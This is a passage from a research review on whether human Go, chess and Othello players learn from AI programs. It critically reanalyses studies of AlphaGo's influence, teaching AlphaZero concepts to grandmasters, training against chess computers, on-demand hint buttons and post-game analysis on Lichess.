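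High tension isn't a sign of good play, though. Moves chosen at random produce more tension than professional play, and beginners produce even more, because they start fights across the board without settling them. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that the rise among professionals must reflect a change of style rather than general improvement. As further evidence, they show that recent professionals have moved closer to the programs in the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured, mainly by capturing more stones.

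Players' style would be expected to change if they had borrowed a pattern. They have seen programs leave groups unsettled and play elsewhere, and now they do the same. Some of the tension may even come from the new openings, if these leave more positions unresolved going into the middle game. The error rates also suggest that understanding has lagged behind. In balanced positions, humans make errors steadily more often through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while a mixed group of programs continues to make few. Players seem to have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as programs do. A better test would compare professionals' error rates before and after 2016 in equally tense positions, where a fall would be real evidence of understanding.

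The rise also began about eight years before AlphaGo, which makes it harder to credit AI with all of it. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to Crazy Stone, an early program that used tree search. But Choi and colleagues looked for an improvement after a version of Crazy Stone was released in 2015 and found none. They put its Elo rating just below 2000, compared with about 3800 for the best humans. At those ratings, Crazy Stone would be expected to win about one game in 30,000. It is hard to see what a professional could have learned from it, especially in 2008, when it was presumably weaker.

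The first part of the rise more likely had human causes. The games come from both Japanese title matches and international cups, so a shift in the mix of tournaments could also have raised the average. Whatever the cause, comparing all games before 2016 with all games after it exaggerates AlphaGo's contribution. Later games should instead be compared with the level tension would have reached without AlphaGo, but the two four-year periods between 2008 and 2015 are too few to estimate that level.

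According to Cerioli and colleagues, Beheim (2025) found that professional opening strategies also changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. This pattern is consistent with both copying and understanding. If players were copying, they would have little left to change once everyone had adopted the better sequences, but players who understood the new openings would also stop changing them after finding good ones.

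The early burst could be more informative than the later calm. If openings were already changing quickly before late 2017, when the quality of play had barely improved, players were imitating AlphaGo's published games without gaining much from them, as we would expect if they copied the moves without understanding the reasons. But "shortly after AlphaGo" is too vague a date to establish this. The slight fall in tension after 2019 may instead suggest some understanding, because players could have overdone the new style at first and then learned when it doesn't work.

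In Go, copying better openings probably explains most of the measured improvement, and borrowed patterns explain the change in the middle game reasonably well. Players could have produced these results without understanding the programs' reasons. This is partly a limitation of the method, because tournament records show only what players did in the positions they happened to reach. An experimenter who chooses the positions can learn much more.

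### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a list of weights, v, most of them zero. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. To find concepts, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line it had judged inferior, and looked for weights that satisfied

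v·z (preferred line) ≥ v·z (inferior line)

at each step. Such weights pick out something that AlphaZero's plan brings about and the inferior plan does not. The researchers also reversed the inequality, to find things that a plan avoids.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers therefore concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because these positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in training. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

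To filter for novelty in the last stage, Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both stages. Schut and colleagues judged novelty by how AlphaZero's network represents the two sets of games, so a grandmaster might still recognise a concept that passed.

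Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

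| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four did better afterwards. The final puzzles were new, so memorised sequences can't explain the improvement. This is the experiment's main advantage over the Go studies.

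Luck is harder to rule out than the published figures imply. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make a lucky result almost impossible, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. No set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these facts gives a standard error below about 0.3. If every puzzle counts as an independent trial, luck alone would produce a rise as large as the one from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51 about 2 or 3% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle.

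The larger problem is that the human study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games between the two tests. The researchers did include a similar control when they taught the student network, and training on random positions improved its performance on a concept much less than training on examples of that concept. Without a control for the players, we can't tell whether they learned the concepts or just realised, after a dozen solutions, that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. However, the first grandmaster solved none of the first 12 puzzles, which suggests that even an elite player's usual search was missing something that a general hint might have supplied.

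The experiment also can't say whether the players would win more games, or whether they could still use the ideas a month later.

One of the puzzles shows what would count as evidence that a player had understood the reason for a move. White can develop a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6, where it weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its starting square.

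A grandmaster would do better on similar puzzles whether they had learned from this example to look for small provocations before a natural move or had understood that the detour works because of the queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the different puzzles for this concept have in common, and they gave the players no explanation, so the players seem more likely to have learned a pattern than to have understood the reason for the move. The researchers could have tested this by adding positions in which Black can answer the queen sacrifice even with the pawn on h6. A player who still went to g5 to set up the sacrifice in those positions would have learned AlphaZero's move but not the reason for it.

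## Playing against a chess program as training

The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment studied AlphaZero's moves without playing against it. Many players instead train by playing against a program. The best evidence on whether this makes them stronger against people comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when programs were far weaker than today.

### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

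The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Manufacturers sold about 300,000 chess computers worldwide in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. Soviet players had almost no access to them because Soviet industry made no competitive model and a Western trade embargo kept foreign ones out. The country's first private chess-computer clubs opened only in 1989.

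Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, treated this as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 tournament players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union from 1970 to 2000, with more than 500,000 games between them. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is at heart one subtraction:

effect of access = change in Western players' ratings − change in Soviet players' ratings

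The change among Soviet players serves as an estimate of how Western players would have changed without chess computers. The regression also controls for age, calendar year and fixed differences between players. Ratings can be compared across the two groups because Soviet and Western players often met in international tournaments even before 1989, so they belonged to roughly the same rating pool.

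If chess computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their advantage once Soviet players could buy the computers too. The two groups followed parallel trends before 1977. As predicted, Western players then gained during the 1980s, and the difference faded after 1989.

In their March 2023 manuscript, Gaessler and Piezunka estimated a small gain of 11 Elo points, with a standard error of about 3. By the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 points on a previously equal opponent can expect to score 51.6% instead of 50%. In games between Western and Soviet players, the Western players' chance of winning also rose by 6 percentage points relative to their opponents', about twice what 11 rating points would produce. The players' moves, as graded by Stockfish, improved by 0.36 centipawns per move, but with a standard error of 0.30 this could easily be chance.

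The estimate covers everyone living where chess computers were on sale, including people who never used one. A manufacturer's survey from 1987 estimated that 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned a chess computer, and tournament players were presumably keener than average. If half of the tournament players trained with one and the rest gained nothing, those who trained gained about 22 points each.

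Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways. Soviet players got chess computers just as their country was changing and many could suddenly travel to foreign tournaments, so their catching up after 1989 is weaker evidence than the Western gain before it.

Comparing players within each region avoids much of this problem. Gaessler and Piezunka looked up the rating of the strongest machine on sale each year and found that only players below that level gained. A general boom in Western chess would not be expected to help only players weaker than that year's best computer. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger, the effect shrank and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero, as it should if the true threshold matters. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, they explain the threshold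 by saying that a player can anticipate a weaker machine's replies and so learns little from them.

It is harder to show that the improvement came from playing against the machines, because computers also gave players databases of games during the 1980s, and a chess computer could suggest moves as well as play them. Early machines played the same opening moves every time they had White, which made them dull opponents, so their owners usually took White themselves. If these practice games helped, people's play should have improved more with White than with Black. The average loss per move fell by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black, but the manuscript reports a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2 for the difference, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

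### Who gained, and what they missed

Players with few human opponents gained most from access to a chess program. Gaessler and Piezunka had no record of anyone's training partners, so they used the number of chess events per player in each country as a proxy. The benefit of access was about a quarter smaller where events were one standard deviation more common. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, which fits the idea that they had been using some tournaments as practice and could now practise at home.

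If weaker players were catching up, the range of ability should also have narrowed. Instead, between 1980 and 1988 the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7 points in Western Europe, where people had chess computers, about half the 15-point increase in the Soviet Union.

The study's best-known finding is that people who trained with computers became worse at exploiting human mistakes. People who are tired or distracted sometimes leave a piece where the opponent can take it for nothing. Chess computers don't have lapses of that kind, so people who train against them get less practice at spotting them. In games between the regions, a blunder by the opponent raised a player's chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points if the player had no access to chess computers and by 29.6 points if the player did.

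That is a difference of 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The weakness is modest, and these players could still exploit blunders. Even in games where the opponent blundered, players with access were about 5 points more likely to win than those without, because their general improvement outweighed what they had missed.

The researchers' definition of a blunder may also account for some of the difference. They counted moves with an unusually large centipawn loss, which hardly matter in a game that is already decided. If players with access reached winning positions more often, more of their opponents' blunders would have come too late to change the result. Repeating the analysis with blunders defined by the drop in winning chances would show whether the definition matters.

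### From weak machines to superhuman ones

None of the machines on sale between 1977 and 1989 was close to superhuman. The first ones played at an amateur level, and programs available to the public didn't match the best humans until the early 2000s. The study therefore shows that people can learn from a computer opponent somewhat stronger than they are, but not whether they can learn from one they can never beat.

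Gaessler and Piezunka found that the benefit grew as the machines improved, but their finding may not extend to current programs, because it covers machines that a good club player could sometimes draw against. A player rated 2000 who faces Stockfish at the rating of 3642 given earlier would expect one draw in more than 6,000 games. The player would lose almost every practice game, whether they had defended well or badly. The program would punish every error, but often for reasons too deep for the player to see.

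Human opponents have also become easier to find. In 1980 a player in a small town might have had nobody suitable to play. Such a player can now find an opponent of equal strength online at any hour, on sites like Lichess, where people played more than a million games a day by 2020. If chess computers helped mainly by replacing missing human partners, practice games against a program should be less useful today than in 1980, however strong the program is.

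### Elite players from 1985 to 2021

Chess programs eventually surpassed the best players, and Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for signs of this in elite play. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they selected the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million decisions by these players and their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

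The researchers expected to find two bursts of improvement, one when powerful home computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s and another when programs based on neural networks followed in the late 2010s. The results don't show this pattern, although the paper's introduction says that the best players improved markedly at both points.

| Group | Pattern of improvement |
|---|---|
| Top 20 overall | Gradual, mostly from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, with no clear jump |
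| Top 20 juniors | A sudden jump around 1999, then slower gains |
| Top 20 seniors | No steady gain until the mid-2010s, then improvement |

The top 20 players' share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose by only about 2% between 1995 and 2010. Neural-network programs had no visible effect on the top 20. The quality of both top players' and juniors' moves fell in 2020 and 2021, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and the strangeness of playing tournaments from home during the pandemic may be reasons. The rise in the quality of seniors' moves began before neural-network programs were available, and it may be an artefact of having few of their games in the early data.

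The juniors were about 200 points weaker than the top players, so programs would have overtaken them several years earlier. Their jump around 1999 is therefore roughly what the chess-computer study would lead us to expect if people improve once the machine is better than they are. The record for the youngest grandmaster followed a similar pattern. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months stood from 1958 to 1991, and by 2002 the record was down to 12 years and 7 months. It has fallen by only three more months since then, although programs have become much stronger.

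By the same reasoning, the top 20 players should have improved suddenly in the mid-2000s, when programs overtook them. A separate analysis of that group found a possible break then, but statistical models with a break at other dates fitted about as well.

Magnus Carlsen's record is just as hard to interpret. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said its influence had made him a very different player. He went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019, though among his best, got slightly lower grades than those of 2012 and 2013. He may have started to play moves that were harder for his opponents but no better by Stockfish's standards, and program-based grading doesn't credit that kind of improvement, as described earlier.

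### Why a trend cannot isolate the program

Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the top players' accuracy and the strength of the best available program. The correlation was 0.57 for juniors and 0.52 for seniors. These figures are weak evidence that the programs made players more accurate, because almost any two things that grew between 1985 and 2021 will be correlated.

The main difficulty is that much else changed at the same time. The internet gave a teenager in Norway the games, opponents and analysis that had once required a strong chess club nearby. The juniors of 1999 got the internet and good programs together, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. The top 20 also changes from year to year, and if more children take up chess seriously, the best 20 will be better even if no individual learns faster. Gaessler and Piezunka could compare each player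 with their own earlier results and with people who had no machine, but by the late 1990s elite chess had no such comparison group left. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence on the late 1990s "largely circumstantial" and say that a natural experiment like the one with Go players in the Korean military would be better.

Ratings don't measure improvement that all players share. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, may have found such an improvement. Draws are more common between stronger players, and in 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023, the share of draws rose from 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The rise also appears when the same two players meet again with the same colours, so it isn't due to a change in who was playing.

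The researchers estimate that a player rated 2000 after the pandemic got results like those of a player rated 2144 before it. They suggest Stockfish 12, the September 2020 version that introduced the neural network, as a possible cause.

That gain seems too large to credit to a better program. It is thirteen times the average gain from the arrival of chess computers, and it would have come from an upgrade to software that was already far beyond any human. More draws don't necessarily mean better play all round, since players who prepare safer openings also draw more. Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe the moves or who used a program, and they say they can't separate the effect of the new Stockfish from other lasting changes in how people prepared during the pandemic. Their study is better evidence that a shared improvement can go unseen in ratings than that a program caused one. If programs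 did cause it, players more likely learned from analysis than from practice games, because superhuman opponents were already easy to find before 2020.

### Opponents that make the wrong mistakes

Lichess offers eight levels of computer opponent, which differ in how far ahead the program may search. Programs weakened in this way don't err as people do. Such a program detects everything within its search limit and nothing beyond it, whereas a human beginner may find a clever idea and then overlook a threat on the very next move.

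Other methods have similar problems. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) includes a weak player's complaint about programs that give away material as a handicap and then play like a grandmaster. The player also describes a position in which any human, however bad, would move a bishop, so a deliberately poor move by the program feels unnatural. Someone who practises against such opponents gets good at taking free material and surviving against grandmaster-level play, neither of which happens much in games between club players.

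McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured the extent of this unnaturalness. They took positions from human games on Lichess and counted how often a program picked the move that the human had played, which is called move-matching accuracy. They sorted the positions by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They excluded the first moves of each game, which many people know by heart, and moves that players rushed with under 30 seconds left.

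Maia is a neural network with the same general design as AlphaZero's, trained on human games to predict the next move a person would make. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games by players within one 100-point rating range. None of them searches ahead, because searching made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
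|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

The right-hand column matters more than the percentages. Every version of Stockfish, however shallow its search, best matched the moves of the strongest players in the test. Each Maia best matched the moves of players near the level of those it learned from, and it also predicted their blunders better than Leela did.

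About half of human moves differ from Maia's, partly because players of the same rating differ from one another. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. In Go, KataGo's human-imitation network predicts the moves of players of a given strength and era, according to *Matilda* (2026).

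Maia seems an obvious solution to the problem of missed blunders. A player rated 1500 could practise against a version trained on the games of 1900-rated players. It would be stronger than the player, as the chess-computer study recommends, but would still make human-like mistakes.

However, Maia, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested it, always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that 60% of players in a position see a threat and defend against it, while the other 40% miss it and play a variety of other moves. Maia will defend every time. It reproduces the mistakes that most players make but leaves out the lapses particular to one person on one day, which Gaessler and Piezunka think trainees need to see. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities would restore those lapses, in this example 40% of the time.

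### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people learn more from a human-like program than from an ordinary one. The closest is a randomised experiment in *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced a single model covering all skill levels. People on Lichess who challenged a Maia program were randomly given either the old version or the new one. They asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time with the new version, almost a percentage point more than with the old, so they were about equally willing to keep playing. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone improved, and they left learning aids for later work. In an article from the University of Toronto, Ashton Anderson, one of Maia's developers, describes plans for a personal version that plays like its user and points out habitual mistakes.

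Other studies come close but varied something other than play against programs. Riedl and Bogert took 3,000 Lichess users who had played programs and related their results against people to how often they analysed their games against programs. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students, but all of them played practice games against a program that adapted to them, so the trial can't show what the games contributed.

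Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they assign players at random to practise against a weakened Stockfish, a Maia somewhat above their level, or other people, and then compare how the groups do in ordinary games against humans. The main obstacle is the number of games required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 Elo points between two groups, researchers would need about 15,000 test games per group, or 50 from each of 300 players, and somewhat more because one player's games resemble each other. That would be impractical for a chess club, but Lichess hosts far more games than that every day.

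## Whether skill remains when the program's help is removed

Someone who practises against a program still has to find their own moves. But most chess software will also show the best move on request, and a player who relies on this can do well in training without working anything out. The best evidence on whether players retain any skill from such help comes from a randomised experiment with chess-club members. A much larger study followed Lichess users who analysed their games after finishing them.

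### A button that shows the best move

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025), in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, recruited chess-club members for 12 weeks of training at home, in addition to their usual coaching. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that there were 216 participants. All had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

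The researchers randomly assigned the students to two versions of the same app. In both, students played against a program set to their level. At critical positions, the app alerted students that there was a best move to find, without naming it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that this was the best move or showed the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. One version also had a button that students could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the app, the button was the only difference.

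After 12 weeks, the students without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. Poulidis explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the students took the tests without AI help, so the figures measure retained skill. The gap remained in follow-up tests some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, where Hamsa Bastani discusses the study.

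Each percentage is a group's improvement relative to its starting performance. If students had first found the best move in 25% of test positions, for example, a 64% improvement would have taken them to 41%. The researchers don't define the scale in these public accounts, so we can't convert the figures into Elo points or games won. The figures are evidently not percentages of a rating, since a 64% gain would have taken a player from 1200 to 1968 in three months.

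The comparison between the groups depends much less on the scale. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same starting level. If that level is 100, the students without the button finished at 164 and those with it at 130, so those with it gained slightly less than half as much and ended about a fifth lower.

### Why the button cost so much

At first, the students with the button played better in their training games. In the first week they pressed it about five times per game, and by week 12 about 11 times, or once every three or four moves. The students without the button steadily improved and eventually did as well in training as those who looked up answers.

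The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many told the researchers that pressing it made the games feel less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the difference in improvement. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the 64% improvement to about 49%. That accounts for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and the other 19 would come from learning less in each game. Practice probably explains even less, because students usually learn less from the last games of a long course than from the first.

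Poulidis attributes the lost learning to requests for help in positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Requests in very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. This is plausible, because students would have found the easy moves anyway and might not have solved the hardest positions even after long thought. But this finding is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers randomised who had the button, while students chose the positions in which to press it. Students who give up quickly on manageable positions may learn more slowly for other reasons.

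The students knew that relying on the tips would not help them later. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked students with the button what they would want in future training, the most common answer, from 40%, was no tips at all. Glessmer thinks these students wanted someone to remove the temptation, although some may just have found the tips annoying.

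Beginners and advanced players both overused the button. Motivated students lost much less, but even they learned less with the button than without it. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the study measured motivation by how many hours a week students had spent on chess beforehand. A student who plays ten hours a week elsewhere gets plenty of practice without a button, so the app could do less damage because it is a smaller part of their training. But Hamsa Bastani reports that motivated students controlled their requests somewhat better, so motivation probably explains at least part of the difference.

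### Help compared with no help

The experiment compared two forms of AI help and had no group that trained without it, so it can't show whether the 64% improvement was more or less than the same students would have achieved by playing the same games with no tips. The alerts could even have held students back a little, because they spared them the work of noticing that a position was critical, which players have to do for themselves in a tournament.

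Glessmer reports that the researchers also looked at students outside the study, who had no access to the app, and that both groups in the study improved more than these students did. So training with the button was probably better than no extra training. But people who join a 12-week course may be keener than those who don't, and the students outside the study also went without the practice games, quizzes, leaderboard and payments, so the comparison is little help in judging the tips themselves.

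*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) did include people who got no help. It used a simpler game, Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Inexperienced players finished a game from a set position against a program that played perfectly. Of these players, 111 could consult a chat assistant built on the language model GPT-5.5, which the researchers supplied with the best move each time, and another 100 had no assistant. Everyone then played two similar positions without an assistant.

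While the assistant was available, its users finished with 27.3 discs out of 64 on average, compared with 21.5 for the others. In the later games, without it, they were only 0.25 discs ahead. The 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.58 to 1.09, so at most about a fifth of the 5.7-disc benefit carried over. The assistant's users still rated their own success in the later games higher than the others rated theirs.

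How people used the assistant was related to how well they played without it later. Those who often asked it for a move had more discs while it was available but fewer after it was removed. Those who often explained their own thinking to it did no better with its help but did better afterwards. Those who did so in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games 1.8 discs ahead of the group that never had an assistant.

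The comparison doesn't show that the assistant caused that lead, because Li and colleagues let people talk to it as they liked. It compares an unusually thoughtful minority with everyone in the other group, which presumably included thoughtful people too. The researchers did check that people who thought aloud were not already better players, but they based this on only one unaided move and two self-ratings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for help also did worse after it was removed.

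The Othello result is good evidence that people can play much better with a program's help and still retain almost none of that skill without it. However, they had help with only one position, whereas the chess students had 12 weeks, and even a good human teacher might not achieve much in a lesson of one position.

### Analysing finished games

Reviewing a game after it ends avoids the main problem with the button, because the player has already done their own thinking. Riedl and Bogert studied whether people on Lichess learn from such reviews, in work that has also appeared as *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*.

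The main data are 403,010 rated games that 52,251 people played against bots, which are programs with their own Lichess accounts. Riedl and Bogert chose these games because Lichess shows whether anyone has requested an analysis of a game but not who did, and in a game against a bot, the human player almost certainly made the request. They included each person's first 50 games, graded the moves with Stockfish 16 and converted the grades into an accuracy score from 0 to 100 for each game. The average score was 88, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

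People requested analysis of 21% of the games they won or drew but only 11% of those they lost. After each analysed loss, a player's later accuracy was 0.05 points higher, and after each analysed win it was 0.05 points lower. The 2024 version of the paper concluded that feedback on losses helps people learn. Even if that were right, the effect would be small, because a player would have to analyse 20 losses to gain one point of accuracy.

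It would be strange if analysing a win made players worse. Riedl and Bogert's method could produce both this result and the improvement after losses without anybody learning or forgetting anything. They compare each player's games after an analysis with the same player's games up to that point. Suppose someone plays 40 games and analyses only the 20th, which they lost. In this data, accuracy in lost games is about 2 points below the overall average. The first 20 games include one known loss, while the last 20 are an ordinary mix. This alone makes the first 20 about 0.1 points worse on average, so the player seems to have improved after the analysis. If the 20th game had been a win, they would seem to have got worse.

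This distortion should shrink as the sample includes more games per player, and the estimates do shrink. The gain per analysed loss is 0.11 points for players' first 30 games, 0.06 for the first 50 and 0.03 for the first 70. The apparent harm per analysed win falls from 0.09 to 0.04 to 0.01. Learning less from each further analysis could also explain the decline for losses, but it would less easily explain why the harm from analysing wins fades.

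Riedl and Bogert avoid the distortion in a separate test that relates analysis of games against bots to accuracy in games against people. Among 2,459 players, each analysed loss was associated with an accuracy gain of 0.15 points (standard error 0.07), and analysed wins had no clear effect. When they count only analysed losses, the gain drops to 0.09 points (standard error 0.06), which could easily be chance.

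They equate the 0.15-point gain with a rise of one standard deviation in rating, or about 300 Elo points. Nobody improves that much by analysing one game. The comparison is wrong because the regression measures how accuracy changes as the same player's rating moves, and over 50 games much of that movement is luck. Across players in the bot games, a rating one standard deviation higher goes with about 1.4 more points of accuracy, so 0.15 points is equivalent to roughly 30 Elo, which would still be a remarkable gain from analysing one game.

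### Correcting for self-selection

Self-selection could also explain the raw gains from analysing losses. Comparing players' results with their own earlier ones controls for fixed differences, such as talent, but not for changes in motivation. Someone who decides to take chess seriously may read a book, concentrate harder and start analysing their losses at the same time, so their play may improve even if the analysis doesn't help.

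To separate the two, researchers need what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether people request analysis but is otherwise unrelated to how well they play. Server failures on random days would be a good instrument because they would make analysis unavailable to keen and lazy players alike. Researchers could then compare how people played after those days with how they played after other days.

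Riedl and Bogert first use instruments and other information about the player to predict whether someone will request analysis. The prediction errors contain everything the instruments can't explain, including changes in motivation. They then add these errors as a control when they estimate the effect of analysis on accuracy. With this correction, the effects of analysing wins and losses both fall to zero. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the feedback.

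This works only if the instruments are unrelated to motivation. The main instrument is whether the player has used the analysis feature before, which Riedl and Bogert describe as awareness of the feature. But a player becomes aware in this sense by choosing to request an analysis, and a keen player will probably do so sooner, so the instrument is itself related to motivation.

Awareness also predicts requests suspiciously well. Its coefficient of 36.53 means that it multiplies the odds of a request by about seven quadrillion, which is more than simply knowing about a feature could. A coefficient this large usually means that one variable follows from the other by definition, and here nobody can have requested an analysis before their first request.

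The other instrument is the number of games that other people analysed on the same day. This is closer to the ideal, because the number should fall when the feature isn't working. But its coefficient is only 0.04, with a standard error of 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument's effect should be more than three times its standard error, so this one is too weak to make up for the problems with awareness.

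Riedl and Bogert make a similar correction for losing, using the opponent's strength as one of the instruments. This works only if a strong opponent affects a player's accuracy solely by making them lose. But strong opponents set harder problems, which lead players to make inaccurate moves, and those moves lose the game. The correction for losses has a coefficient of −5.17, nearly the same as the 5-point difference in accuracy between lost games and other games. It therefore mostly reflects that people play worse in the games they lose, and doesn't measure motivation.

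The reported regression has other oddities. A variable so closely related to accuracy should greatly increase the share of variation the regression explains, but Riedl and Bogert report that share as 0.18 both with and without it. They also mark effects of 0.00 as highly significant but interpret them as zero.

The corrected result is therefore no more reliable than the raw one. Riedl and Bogert are probably right that keen players would have improved anyway, but their data can't show whether analysis added anything. They also know only that a player requested an analysis, not whether the player studied it for an hour or just glanced at the score.

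### The gap between stronger and weaker players

Stronger players requested analysis of their losses more often than weaker ones. Riedl and Bogert also estimated that each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. They conclude that access to AI feedback widens the skill gap.

The difference is tiny at the rate people use the feature. Someone who analyses 15% of their first 50 games has seven or eight analyses, and at that number the stronger half would gain about 0.12 points more than the weaker half, or about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The estimate also conflicts with the paper's own regression, because both halves gain here but the regression gives an average effect of zero before any correction.

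More importantly, Riedl and Bogert did not correct this estimate for self-selection. They argue that keen players would have improved just as much without the feature. If so, the gap would have widened without it too. Their numbers may correctly describe who improves on Lichess, but they are not evidence that the program caused the gap.

### Fewer openings

Riedl and Bogert also found that players narrowed their choice of openings as they analysed more games. Doubling the number of analysed games was associated with about 3% higher odds that a player would repeat a recent opening, and the increase was somewhat larger for stronger players. This too could be self-selection, because a player who starts to take chess seriously often settles on a few openings and studies them.

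For better causal evidence, they compared how varied openings were just before and just after each of 42 updates to the Lichess site between 2020 and 2023. The release notes for 24 of these updates mentioned "analysis". If analysis makes players more alike, variety should fall after those updates but not after the other 18. They also tried 100 random dates, around which variety should not change. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations of daily variety.

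| Event | Comparing 15 days before and after | Comparing 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Update that mentions analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Other update | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Random date | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The results fit the prediction, and all the changes after updates are statistically significant. But the rise after the other updates is as large as the fall after the analysis updates, which suggests that something besides analysis affects these figures. Riedl and Bogert suggest that the other updates improved the site's puzzles and so exposed players to more varied positions. Better puzzles seem unlikely to change people's openings within 15 days, and better analysis seems hardly more likely to do so.

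The updates also came too close together. There were 42 in about 920 days, or one every 22 days on average, so the days after one update were often the days before the next. Riedl and Bogert also do not show that people requested more analysis after the 24 analysis updates. A note that mentions analysis could describe a repair or a new menu.

The sample also appears to be small. Riedl and Bogert describe their measure as covering the whole platform, but it evidently covers only games against bots. They had to leave out days with fewer than 100 games, whereas Lichess users play about three million games a day. People often play bots to practise a particular opening, and may play more varied chess against other people.

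The Lichess updates therefore add little evidence that programs are making players' openings more alike. Riedl and Bogert also acknowledge that some of the openings that players gave up may have been bad.

### Why professionals could still have gained

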